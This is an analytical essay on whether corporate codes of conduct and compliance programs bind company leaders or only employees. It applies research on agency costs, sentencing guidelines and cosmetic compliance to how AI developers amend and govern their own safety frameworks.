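# Whether Corporate Codes Constrain Company Leaders or Only Employees

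## Codes of conduct, compliance programs and AI safety frameworks

A code of conduct, also called a code of ethics, is a company's written rules of behavior for the people who work for it. Stevens noted in *An Analysis of Corporate Ethical Code Studies* (1994) that these codes run from one paragraph to more than fifty pages. They usually cover matters such as conflicts of interest, gifts, the use of company property and obedience to the law. They differ from professional codes, which guide the members of an occupation whoever employs them, and from mission statements, which set out what business a company is in.

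Since 2023, developers of advanced AI have published AI safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks before they train, use or release a model. These frameworks cover strategic decisions, meaning choices about a company's direction that only its leaders can make. Leaders here are the directors and senior executives who can set, interpret and change the company's rules. Researchers have studied ordinary codes of conduct since at least 1980 but have had only about three years to study safety frameworks. How far the older findings apply to these frameworks depends largely on whether written company rules have ever constrained leaders, or only their employees.

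### The bribery scandals and the spread of codes

The department-store chain J. C. Penney had a code in 1913, but most codes came much later, and Stevens links their rapid spread to the Watergate affair and the bribery scandals that followed it. Stanley Sporkin, head of enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was watching the Watergate hearings when he realized that companies must have made the political payments under discussion without properly disclosing them. His staff then found slush funds that companies had used for politics at home and business abroad, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. In August 1975 the aircraft maker Lockheed admitted paying more than $200 million to foreign consultants over five years. One investigator guessed that perhaps half of the Fortune 500 had made illegal payments.

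Managers had often approved these payments, and directors had either not noticed or not questioned them, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Center for Audit Quality Gallery on Corporate Governance*. Congress responded in December 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which ECI's short history of the compliance field, *Historical Perspective on the E&C Practice* (2021), describes as the first attempt by any country to make bribing foreign officials a crime. The act set a $1 million penalty for companies, allowed jail terms and smaller penalties for individual officers, and added accounting and record-keeping duties, the SEC Historical Society notes. Companies meanwhile wrote codes, partly to repair their reputations. By 1980, having a code was becoming the norm, according to White and Montgomery's *Corporate Codes of Conduct*, which drew on a survey of 673 corporate financial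 officers.

Modern codes are therefore in large part a response to misconduct that managers approved and that brought their companies business. Yet Cressey and Moore (1983), in *Managerial Values and Corporate Codes of Ethics*, read 119 codes, most of them from the mid-1970s, and found more attention to misconduct that would lower a firm's profits than to similar misconduct that might raise them.

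### Liability, sentencing and the compliance program

Liability law gave companies another reason to write codes. Under the common-law doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for the wrongful acts of its employees, and in the twentieth century this doctrine became the basis for holding corporations criminally liable. A code lets the company argue that the employee acted against instructions. Stevens points out that courts have not always accepted this argument, so a company that told its employees to obey the law may still be liable when one of them breaks it.

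In 1991 the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines federal judges use in setting punishments, tied a convicted company's fine to a culpability score, an approach Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022) describe as "carrot and stick" in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. The score starts at five points, and having an effective compliance program at the time of the offense lowers it by three. A company normally forfeits this reduction if a director or senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. Only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced over thirty years received this reduction, and Grilli and colleagues consider the guidelines' main achievement to be the wide acceptance of their criteria for a good compliance program.

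A compliance program is the training, reporting channels, monitoring, investigations and discipline that are meant to make a code or the law effective inside a firm. The current criteria, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), have seven elements:

1. The company sets standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. The board oversees the program, a senior executive takes overall responsibility for it, and named staff run it from day to day with direct access to the board.
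3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
4. It trains its people, including directors and executives.
5. It monitors, audits and evaluates, and gives employees a way to report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation.
6. It backs the program with incentives and discipline, and does so consistently.
7. When it detects a crime, it responds and repairs whatever in the program failed.

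Leaders appear in this list both as people who run the program and as people it must train and, where necessary, discipline.

### How an AI safety framework works

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company proceeds only with stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

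OpenAI reached such a threshold in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and its framework called for stronger safeguards at that level.

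Anthropic wanted its policy to serve as an internal "forcing function" that would get staff to build safeguards sooner by making them a condition of launching a model. Anthropic says this worked for its protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. The higher levels proved more difficult, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and moved its most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

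Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves deployment decisions to the people it is supposed to restrain. In the July 2026 version, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide whether to deploy, and the board usually learns of the decision afterwards. Ordinary codes of conduct have no close equivalent, since few companies let sales staff approve their own expense claims.

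### Conduct against the firm and conduct on its behalf

Conduct against the firm is wrongdoing that costs the firm money, such as theft, kickbacks or an undisclosed conflict of interest. A purchasing manager who takes a kickback from a supplier, for example, causes the firm to overpay. Conduct on behalf of the firm is wrongdoing or risk-taking that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders, such as a sales manager paying a bribe to win a contract.

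The distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. A bribe can cost the company far more in fines than the contract was worth, and an executive who inflates the company's results may be thinking mainly of a bonus. The sensible test is who stood to gain when the person acted, regardless of what happened later. The definition includes risk-taking because, by this test, releasing a risky product early is in the same category as bribery, even though it may be legal and the person who does it may think it right.

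Compliance programs cover more than conduct against the firm. The sentencing guidelines aim at crimes for which the company itself would be liable, which do not include theft from the company. The law has thus pushed programs toward conduct on behalf of the firm, even where the codes emphasize theft and conflicts of interest.

### Waivers, amendments and decoupling

A leader who wants to do something a rule forbids can seek a waiver or an amendment. A waiver exempts a particular person or case from a rule that stays in force. For example, a board might let the finance chief keep a stake in a supplier even though the code forbids such holdings. An amendment changes the rule, so the conduct is no longer a breach. If the board instead rewrote the code to allow stakes in suppliers, the finance chief would need no permission and there would be no exception to record.

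A small episode at Anthropic shows the difference. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days later than its policy's three-month interval allowed. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which may well be right, but the change also meant that finishing three days after the three-month mark was no longer a breach. The current policy also contains something close to a standing waiver, which lets Anthropic depart from the risk mitigations described in its published risk reports so long as it tracks and reports noteworthy deviations.

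Companies routinely amend these documents. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had come near the Critical threshold. These changes don't prove evasion. The technology changes quickly, and some amendments tighten the rules, so one has to read each amendment to know whether it tightens or loosens them. An April 2026 amendment to Anthropic's policy, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports.

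Leaders can also leave a rule unchanged and ignore it. This is called decoupling: the company adopts a formal policy but makes decisions as before. Decoupling is harder to detect than an amendment because the rule's text stays the same.

### An expense claim and a model release

Suppose a salesperson claims expenses for client dinners that never took place. In a second case, suppose an AI company finds in testing that its new model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. The safeguards need another two months, a rival will launch in three weeks, and the chief executive wants to release the model now.

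| Question | Salesperson who pads expenses | Chief executive who wants an early release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | The salesperson | The company and its investors, and the chief executive along with them |
| Who is harmed? | The company | Mostly outsiders, perhaps much later; the company too if things go badly |
| Who would notice? | The supervisor, the accounts department, an auditor | Safety staff; outsiders only if the company publishes its reasoning or somebody talks |
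| Who can punish? | Any manager up the line | The board, and a regulator where the law applies |
| Who can change the rule? | People well above the salesperson | The chief executive, usually with the board's consent |

Enforcement is easy in the expense case because the company that loses the money also holds the receipts and can dismiss the culprit. The facts are also simple, since the question is whether the dinner took place.

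Holding the chief executive to the framework is harder at nearly every step. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they answer to shareholders who stand to gain from the launch. A hospital that attackers might later break into with the model's help does not know that anyone is making a decision. Safety staff do know, and they can object, resign or file a report. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of possible breaches and updates the board on them quarterly. But staff cannot discipline the chief executive, and a board that agrees with the chief executive can amend the framework before any breach occurs.

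Company leaders may also honestly doubt whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. Unlike an employee who pads an expense claim, a chief executive can also argue in good faith that waiting would harm the public. Anthropic's current policy includes a version of this argument, that if one developer pauses while others press on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace.

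Chief executives do sometimes choose to wait. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down but not stopping, and writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead at many points for the sake of its mission. The pause is real evidence of restraint but weaker evidence that a written rule caused it, because Anthropic's policy lets the company pause whether or not any commitment requires it.

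There is little dispute that most codes formally apply to leaders. Early codes were stricter for leaders in one respect. According to Stevens, White and Montgomery found that most firms made officers and key employees sign the code periodically, while only about a quarter asked this of other staff. It is uncertain whether being covered by a code restrains leaders, and in which kinds of decision.

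The salesperson and the chief executive differ both in rank and in whether the company gains from their misconduct. A chief executive who charges a family holiday to the company has high rank but acts against the firm, so the board has good reason to object and a code may work quite well. A salesperson who bribes a customer has low rank but brings in revenue, so a supervisor with a sales target may prefer not to investigate, although the threat of liability gives the company a reason to. An early model release combines high rank with a gain to the company, so self-interest gives people the least reason to enforce the rule.

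## Theory of why leaders are harder to bind than employees

Economists call it an agency relationship when one person acts on behalf of another, and they call the losses from the two people's differing interests agency costs. A company is a chain of these relationships. Shareholders rely on directors, directors on executives, and executives on everyone else, and at each link the people doing the work know more about it than the people they answer to. A purchasing manager, for example, knows whether a supplier's price includes a kickback, while the owners see only the invoice. A code of conduct tells employees what the company forbids, and a compliance program raises the chance of catching those who do it anyway.

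This account explains conduct against the company well. It explains much less when a leader breaks a rule for the company's benefit, because the chief executive may have chosen the compliance officer and may set the officer's budget.

Ordinary employees also break rules for the company's benefit, but their reward for doing so depends on leaders' decisions. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, points out that the profit from most corporate crimes goes to the firm. The employee gains indirectly, through the raises, promotions and job security that come with good short-run figures. A company could reduce the temptation by rewarding long-run results instead, but its leaders would have to make that change.

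### Comply, breach or amend

An employee who wants to do something the code forbids can either comply or break the rule. A leader can also get the rule changed or waived. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of these extra options.

Let G be the gain from the forbidden act, p the chance of punishment and S the severity of the punishment for the person who receives it. The expected punishment is pS, and an employee complies if G is less than pS. Let A be the burden on a leader of amending or waiving the rule, which might include arguing with the board, answering questions from staff and losing some trust outside the company. A leader who accepts that burden can take G without risking punishment. The leader therefore complies only if G is less than both pS and A. Otherwise, the leader breaks the rule if pS is less than A, and amends or waives it if A is less than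 pS.

Suppose the gain is 10 and the punishment costs 40.

| Chance of punishment (p) | Expected punishment (pS) | Cost of amending (A) | Employee | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 3 | Breaches, net gain 8 | Breaches, net gain 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 3 | Complies | Amends, net gain 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | Complies | Complies |
| 0.05 | 2 | 15 | Breaches, net gain 8 | Breaches, net gain 8 |

Making punishment ten times as likely deters the employee but reduces the leader's profit by only one unit. Once p passes 7.5 percent, amending the code costs the leader less than breaching it, so even certain punishment would not produce compliance while A remains at 3. Raising A alone doesn't work either, as the last row shows, because a leader who is unlikely to be punished can breach the code without amending it.

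A company with no recorded breaches may therefore have followed its rules or weakened them. If it softens its ethics code, or turns a commitment into a recommendation as Anthropic did in February 2026, conduct that the old rule prohibited no longer counts as a breach. The model doesn't distinguish evasions from sensible corrections, and making rules hard enough to amend to stop evasion will also keep some bad rules in place.

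Amendments also last, which makes them more attractive than the table suggests. If A is 15, a leader who expects the rule to block one deal worth 10 will comply, but one who expects it to block two such deals will amend it, since together they are worth 20. Rules that often get in a leader's way are therefore under the most pressure. Waivers don't have this advantage if each new case needs its own.

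The model leaves out conscience, which matters a good deal. Arlen thinks employees generally prefer to obey the law and break it mainly under strong pressure, and there is no obvious reason to think executives are less law-abiding. The model also treats p as the same for everyone, although a leader who controls the investigators can lower it.

Most compliance scholarship deals mainly with p and S because it concerns the law, which a company cannot amend. An AI safety framework consists largely of rules that the company wrote and can rewrite. Scholars who find that leaders escape legal rules are therefore studying rules that are easier to enforce than a company's own.

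### Why a company may prefer not to look

Arlen explains why large fines can lead companies to watch their staff less closely. Monitoring, investigating and reporting discourage crime, but they also make the government more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur and punish the company for them. If the fine is the same however well the company behaved, the company may be better off knowing less about its employees' crimes.

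Suppose a company discovers a crime that the government has only a 20 percent chance of detecting and punishing on its own. If the full fine would be $100 million, keeping quiet costs the company $20 million on average. Reporting guarantees punishment, so it makes financial sense only if it reduces the fine to less than $20 million.

Arlen then checks whether the federal sentencing guidelines offer discounts of that size. The culpability score of a company with at least 5,000 employees rises from the usual five points to ten if senior managers took part in the crime or condoned it. If the company reports the crime promptly, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, its fine falls by half, so it can expect to pay less by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. A company that starts with only five points can cut its fine by 90 to 95 percent by taking the same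 steps. The discount is thus much smaller for crimes involving leaders of large firms, the crimes Arlen considers hardest for the government to detect on its own.

The calculation is convincing as an account of the guidelines, but the evidence that companies respond to it is weaker. Arlen cites a finding that crimes at publicly held firms lasted as long after the guidelines took effect as before, which fits the theory but could have other causes. Since 1999, federal prosecutors have also increasingly spared companies a conviction if they report and cooperate. This is a far larger reward than the guidelines offer, so Arlen's figures apply best to companies that cannot count on it.

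Larger penalty discounts give companies more reason to confess a crime, but they also reduce the expected penalty for committing it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) modeled misconduct that is both harmful and profitable, and found that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or adopt compliance programs can increase the total harm. Arlen would keep combined civil and criminal liability equal to the full harm of the crime, so that owners still want to prevent it.

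Whether the discount does more good than harm depends partly on who decides to commit the crime. If a regional sales manager pays a bribe, head office learns of it later, and a discount may persuade it to report. A chief executive who approved the bribe could have allowed for the discount when deciding. Arlen's analysis mostly concerns companies whose shareholders had no part in the crime, and it is strongest when top management had no part in it either.

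Fines may in any case be too small for Arlen's solution to work. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, writes that corporate fines, even record ones, seldom affect a company's share price. *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs*, a brief from Stanford's CDDRL research center, explains that authorities hold back partly because a very large fine would also hurt employees and customers. Fining managers personally avoids this problem. Shareholders could try to cancel the effect by giving managers more stock, so that misconduct pays even after the fine, but this is very expensive for shareholders in the model the brief describes.

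### Managers who gain from weak policing

Even a perfectly designed corporate fine is weakened because shareholders pay it while managers decide how much the company polices itself. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, use the term "policing agency costs" for the private benefits that lead managers to police less than shareholders would want. A manager may profit from the wrongdoing itself or from not having to stop it. Arlen and Kahan add that senior managers may resist oversight even when they intend to obey the law, because a compliance officer who can question their decisions reduces their power.

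Arlen and Kahan give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers installed devices that lowered the cars' emissions during official tests. When they wrote, it was unclear whether the top managers had known. But those managers had long wanted Volkswagen to become the world's largest carmaker, and they had not set up a compliance program designed to catch such devices. Weak compliance may have hurt shareholders but suited executives who wanted to run the industry's largest company.

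Arlen and Kahan expect this problem to be serious in only some publicly held firms, depending on pay, the board, the line of business and how long managers expect to stay. A controlling shareholder who watches the managers can reduce it. When the controlling shareholders run the company themselves, a fine on the company reaches the wrongdoers directly, but nobody inside the firm is in a good position to enforce a code against them.

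Armour, Gordon and Min (2018) argue in *Short-Changing Compliance* that paying managers in company stock, which was meant to align their interests with those of shareholders, does the reverse for compliance. They imagine a company with a 5 percent chance each year of an investigation for misconduct, led by a chief executive who will sell her stock after six years, about the average time in the job. The chance of an investigation is roughly 26 percent before she sells and about 64 percent over twenty years. She bears the full cost of compliance in lower profits now, while much of the benefit arrives after she has sold. Stock options add to the problem because once an option is worthless, its holder has little reason to care whether a scandal is bad or disastrous.

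Armour and colleagues argue that investors can't see when a company is neglecting compliance, because companies disclose very little about their compliance programs. If investors could see the neglect, they would mark down the company's shares at once and the chief executive would suffer for it. Armour and colleagues also suggest that managers keep quiet because announcing heavy spending on compliance may alarm investors instead of reassuring them, since the companies with the most to gain from such spending are those with the greatest risk of misconduct.

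Directors ought to correct managers' short horizon, but directors of US public companies now receive most of their pay in stock too. Armour and colleagues found that in 2016 only 3.4 percent of public companies had a separate board committee for compliance, or 5.1 percent counting any committee with "compliance" in its name. A widely cited survey by the accounting firm PwC had reported 20 percent. Its figure was probably higher because companies that take compliance seriously are more likely to answer such surveys.

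The six-year example shows that the incentive exists but not how strongly executives respond to it. Armour and colleagues cite scandals that fit the theory, including those at Volkswagen and the bank Wells Fargo, but they chose these cases because compliance had failed. Shareholders also have some power to counter the incentive. *Vicarious Liability for Managerial Myopia* (Spindler, 2017) models shareholders who decide how much stock to give a short-sighted manager, knowing that stock encourages both hard work and misreporting. In this model, fines on the company alone can deter misreporting as well as any penalty could, because shareholders consider the expected fines when they set the manager's pay.

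Much therefore depends on whether shareholders control pay. Arlen and Kahan doubt that they do, because managers at many public companies have considerable influence over their own incentive pay. Spindler's result also concerns false reporting, for which the law imposes a fine. A company that departs from its own voluntary policy may face no fine, in which case shareholders have no expected penalty to consider.

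### Blame-shifting and cosmetic compliance

A leader can also profit from a breach that somebody else commits. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that companies buy compliance programs much as they buy insurance. A company spends enough to persuade prosecutors that it is a good corporate citizen. When a crime comes to light, its lawyers help the government build a case against "wayward" subordinates, and the company receives a smaller penalty or none. Once the company has shifted the risk, it has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

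In Laufer's account, top managers make this dangerous when they "wink" at wrongdoing. They press middle managers for results, avoid learning how the results come about and express shock when a scandal breaks. In the early 1960s, after hearings on antitrust violations among makers of electrical equipment, Senator Estes Kefauver similarly said that top executives often took great pains not to know about violations under their noses. In the model, the leader shares in G while a subordinate bears most of pS.

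Laufer's central claim, that buying compliance can increase wrongdoing, is less secure than his account of winking. He sorts companies by their spending on compliance and their top managers' tolerance of illegality. He expects the most wrongdoing where spending is low and tolerance is high, a moderate amount where both are high, and little where tolerance is low, whatever the company spends. This implies that spending reduces wrongdoing even when leaders wink at it, which undercuts his central claim. The difference between good and bad companies comes mostly from the leaders' attitude, which a compliance program may do little to change. Prosecutions of subordinates are also weak evidence of scapegoating, since some subordinates commit crimes without anyone's encouragement.

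Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, focuses on what happens to rules after they are written. No rule covers every case, so people must fill the gaps when they apply and enforce it. Krawiec warns that companies, their lawyers and their compliance staff do much of this, and they have the largest stake in how the gaps are filled. In many areas of US law, from environmental protection to employment discrimination, a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that it has an "effective" compliance structure. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not, and concluded that they may largely be window dressing.

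There is better reason to doubt that programs work than to conclude that they don't. A good program uncovers offenses that a bad one would miss, so a company with many recorded offenses may just be looking harder. Companies with serious problems may also buy the largest programs. Both possibilities make a real benefit hard to detect and make it easy for a company to claim one.

A leader can also leave the rule unchanged and interpret it generously, an option suggested by Krawiec's argument about gaps but missing from the model. If a code forbids "excessive" gifts, the executive who decides what counts as excessive doesn't need a waiver. If an AI safety framework requires safeguards once a model can give "significant" help to an attacker, the same is true of the executive who judges the test results. Interpreting a rule is usually easier than amending it because the text doesn't change and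 there may be nothing to announce. Raising A therefore restrains leaders only if the rule is fairly precise or someone else has the final say on what it means.

### Leaders who want to bind themselves

Leaders often have good reasons to want a rule they cannot easily escape, although this section has so far described leaders who want to escape it. A researcher choosing between employers may prefer the company whose safety promises look reliable. A hospital may give its records only to a supplier it trusts, and a legislature may leave an industry alone if the industry appears to restrain itself. A company that can drop its promises at any time will find it harder to get these benefits. Leaders may also want to bind their colleagues and successors, whom they trust less than themselves.

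Reputation can make such promises hold by raising the cost of amendment. Suppose that in the earlier example the company's reputation for keeping its word is worth 12, and that it would lose this reputation by amending the rule. A then rises from 3 to 15 and, with p at 0.5, the leader complies out of self-interest, because breaking the promise would cost more than it gained.

Reputation restrains the leader only if outsiders notice the amendment, see it as a broken promise and can take their talent or business elsewhere. The gain from the forbidden act must also stay below the loss from amending the code. If the gain rises from 10 to 18, the leader will amend despite a loss of 15. Reputation therefore protects a promise better in ordinary times than when keeping it would mean giving up the company's most valuable product ever.

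Some leaders have submitted to oversight that they could have avoided. *The Criminalization of Compliance* (Haugh, 2017) describes how Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, and its general counsel, Tom Dunlap, created a program in which company lawyers acted like aggressive antitrust regulators. The lawyers trained employees in the rules and then searched their files at random, beginning with senior managers. Admirers credited the program with sparing Intel the kind of litigation that Microsoft was facing, and recommended it to other companies. But major antitrust cases against Intel followed. The case shows that leaders can sincerely invite scrutiny of their own files without settling whether the company's strategy is lawful. It doesn't prove that self-binding failed, because Intel might have done worse without the program.

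The evidence on whether investors punish misconduct is mixed. Coffee observes that record fines rarely move share prices, which suggests that the market imposes little extra cost. Armour and colleagues, however, associate the penalties in the scandals they discuss with sharp falls in the share price. Both may be right, since investors may have already reacted to the scandal by the time the fine arrives. We can learn little from either observation about employees and customers, who may care about a broken promise even when it doesn't affect profits.

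More disclosure might strengthen all these reactions. The law professor Ramirez argues that compulsory disclosure of ethics and compliance practices could start a race to the top, as companies competed to find the practices that most improve long-run performance. A universal requirement would also remove the problem Armour and colleagues identified, because no company would attract suspicion by being the only one to disclose. AI developers already publish their safety frameworks, which helps outsiders spot amendments but not decoupling.

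A leader can make a promise more credible by giving somebody else control over it. Arlen and Kahan describe how prosecutors impose this arrangement on companies they don't trust, through agreements that spare them a conviction. Some agreements assign precise duties to particular people, so shareholders know whom to blame. Others move oversight away from the managers who benefit when it is weak. The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb, for example, had to send certain reports to a board chair who could not also be the chief executive. Other companies have had to accept an outside monitor who reports to the government.

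Outside directors are only a partial solution, whatever their legal duties, because they often lack the time and information to supervise compliance closely. An outside monitor under an agreement with prosecutors raises both p and A, because the monitor is more independent and managers cannot amend the agreement by themselves. A company could voluntarily give an outsider similar powers to inspect the evidence and veto changes to a rule. Its leaders would take a risk by promising this, since the outsider might also veto a change they honestly believed was right.

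## What corporate codes and AI safety frameworks say about leaders

The texts of codes and frameworks show who can formally interpret and change a company's rules. Most researchers who read early codes of conduct asked only which subjects they covered, so their results are only indirect evidence about leaders. AI safety frameworks are newer and far fewer, so it is practical to read them clause by clause to see who makes decisions, who can refuse, and who can interpret or amend the rules.

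### The subjects that codes cover

Most studies of codes use content analysis. The researcher lists subjects and records which ones appear in each code, sometimes with a grade for emphasis. This produces comparable figures for hundreds of codes, but a company doesn't necessarily enforce the subjects its code discusses most.

Stevens collected the results of the main early studies. White and Montgomery checked 30 codes for 36 subjects. Conflicts of interest appeared in 73 percent of the codes, and the duty to obey federal law and the misuse of company assets each appeared in 67 percent. Chatov (1980) sorted the contents of 281 codes and found extortion, gifts and kickbacks at the top of the list of forbidden behavior. In Cressey and Moore's 119 codes, conflicts of interest again appeared most often, while fewer than half of the codes discussed the integrity of the company's financial records.

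Mathews (1987) used the longest list, 64 subjects, and graded how strongly 202 Fortune 500 companies' codes addressed each one. The companies emphasized illegal acts and misconduct against the firm. They gave little space to product quality, product safety or the environment.

These codes did address some conduct on behalf of the firm. Sanderson and Varner (1984) read 39 codes from the largest American companies and found rules on political contributions in 72 percent of them, slightly more than had rules on conflicts of interest. Antitrust appeared in 59 percent. Illegal contributions and price-fixing usually benefit the company unless they are discovered. But Sanderson and Varner also found that about three-quarters of the content concerned compliance with federal law. The codes mostly left out conduct that profits the company and endangers outsiders without clearly breaking a law, such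 as releasing a risky product early.

A later and broader study partly changes this picture. In *Multinational Corporation Codes of Conduct*, Bondy, Matten and Moon examined the websites of 150 corporations, the 50 largest by 2002 revenue in each of Britain, Canada and Germany. Social responsibility, defined as covering at least two of social, environmental, economic and ethical issues, was the main focus of 31 percent of voluntarily adopted codes. Workplace issues such as conflicts of interest and harassment came second at 21 percent. Bondy and colleagues still conclude that companies use codes mainly for traditional business purposes, and no company gave advancing social responsibility as a reason for adopting a code.

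In the same study, Bondy and colleagues compared the tone of the voluntary codes with that of the companies' other documents on social responsibility, such as policies and reports. Nearly a third of the codes gave commands, using phrases such as "shall not" and sometimes threatening sanctions. Only 1.5 percent of the other documents did so, while 82 percent made commitments, describing what the company cares about and perhaps what it plans to do. Companies thus tended to give prohibitions to their staff and statements of intent to outsiders. A statement of intent is harder to breach because nobody can be sure when the company has failed to keep it.

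### Whom the codes address and who enforces them

Sanderson and Varner found that most of the codes they read were addressed to "all employees". They suggested that companies write separate codes for managers and for everyone else, which Stevens thought unwise because it invites a double standard. The objection is fair if the managers' code is laxer. However, a code that applies equally to everyone will tend to cover only what everyone does, such as claiming expenses and accepting gifts. Only a few people decide whether to launch a product, so a rule about launches has to be written for them. AI safety frameworks are, in effect, separate codes for such decisions.

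Some companies intended their codes for managers or directors. In a 1987 survey of 300 senior executives by the Conference Board, a business research group, 66 percent said everyone in the company received the code, and another 33 percent said middle and top managers did. Schlegelmilch and Langlois (1990) surveyed 200 of the largest British, French and German companies and found that 26 percent of those with codes restricted them to certain groups, such as managers or directors.

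Enforcement is a bigger problem for the theory that codes bind leaders. Stevens reports that Cressey and Moore found most codes relied on upper management to enforce them, rather than on an outside agency or people's own integrity. Two-thirds of the codes also referred readers elsewhere for questions about what a provision meant. Many readers probably had questions, since Sanderson and Varner rated 38 of the 39 codes they studied "difficult" or "very difficult" to read. Under such a code, a manager can explain the rules to an employee and punish breaches, but the code constrains a member of upper management only if a colleague or the board is willing to act.

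Companies seldom write codes specifically for directors on their own initiative. Bondy and colleagues classed 96 codes as mainly about corporate governance, or how a company's board and top management run it and answer for it. Governments, financial regulators or industry bodies had made 87 of these mandatory. Many were copies of a shared text, such as Britain's Combined Code. In Canada, where only 15 percent of the codes were mandatory, none was mainly about governance and 37 percent were mainly about the workplace. Three countries are too few to prove that regulation made the difference, but the pattern fits the theory that leaders have little reason to write rules for themselves.

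Bondy and colleagues also found that "board members and employees" were the most common audience, accounting for 39 percent of the voluntary codes and 55 percent of all codes. This confirms that codes formally cover directors, but because the category combines the two groups, it can't show how many codes set requirements for directors that don't also apply to employees.

After the accounting scandals of 1998 to 2001, American regulators required public companies to provide a code of ethics and expected each to write its own. *The Cut and Paste Society* (Holder-Webb and Cohen, 2012) compared the codes of 75 US firms in five industries and found that their contents and even their language had converged. Much of the wording was vague, which made the codes less able to constrain what the firms did.

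Financial reporting was the exception. These passages also contained legal boilerplate, but they gave concrete guidance and insisted emphatically on honest accounts. This matters because senior executives often commit accounting fraud themselves, and because inflated results can benefit the company for a while. Companies can evidently write clear rules about such conduct.

The reason they did so here is less obvious. Holder-Webb and Cohen think companies saw the scandals as failures of financial reporting and responded to that. Companies may also have written most carefully about the conduct that prosecutors and investors were most likely to examine. False accounts hurt investors, who can sell their shares or sue, while people harmed by an unsafe product may have neither option until long afterwards. On either explanation, companies wrote the specific rule because outsiders pressed them about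 a specific kind of conduct, and used general language where they had only a general duty to have a code. Holder-Webb and Cohen's study is the newest described here, and codes may well have changed since 2012.

### From wording to conduct

Mathews compared the text of companies' codes with federal agencies' accusations of illegal activity against those companies and found only a weak relationship. She concluded that codes did not demonstrate self-regulation or a culture that discouraged crime. By contrast, Stevens reports that 79 percent of respondents to a law firm's 1987 survey called their company's code effective.

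Mathews's comparison deserves more weight than the companies' opinion of their own codes, but it also has limits. Federal agencies don't find every violation, and, as with compliance programs, the companies in most trouble may adopt the strictest codes. The weak link also has a simpler explanation. If a code mostly covers conflicts of interest and the misuse of assets, even perfect obedience would do little to prevent pollution or price-fixing. Mathews's result is therefore better evidence about the codes companies had than about what a code aimed at strategic decisions could do.

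The text of a code or framework is better evidence that a power is missing than that an existing power works. If no clause lets anyone outside management refuse a product launch, the document contains no formal obstacle to an executive who wants to launch. If such a clause exists, the people who hold the right may never use it, or may never learn of the decision in time. Even a missing clause does not prove that a leader is unconstrained, because a board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive under its general authority whatever the policy contains. The clauses of AI safety frameworks are still worth reading closely, because they determine what a leader would have to do to get around them.

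### Who decides under Anthropic's policy

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy centers on risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Staff experts draft each report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both the report and the criticism before making their decision, then send all three to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Including the criticism is useful because directors who see only a finished report may not know that anyone disagreed.

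The two leaders can't decide alone in one situation. Suppose a new model would make it much easier to break into corporate networks, but three rivals already sell models that are nearly as capable. Anthropic might concede that the danger is high but argue that its own release would add little to it. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. When such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

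The veto is well placed because an executive under competitive pressure can easily argue that others are doing the same thing, and that argument can justify almost any release as long as at least one rival is careless. Anthropic must also describe in the report what it knows about its rivals' safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. No rule in the studies of ordinary codes resembles this veto, which takes a decision away from the chief executive because of the kind of reason given for it.

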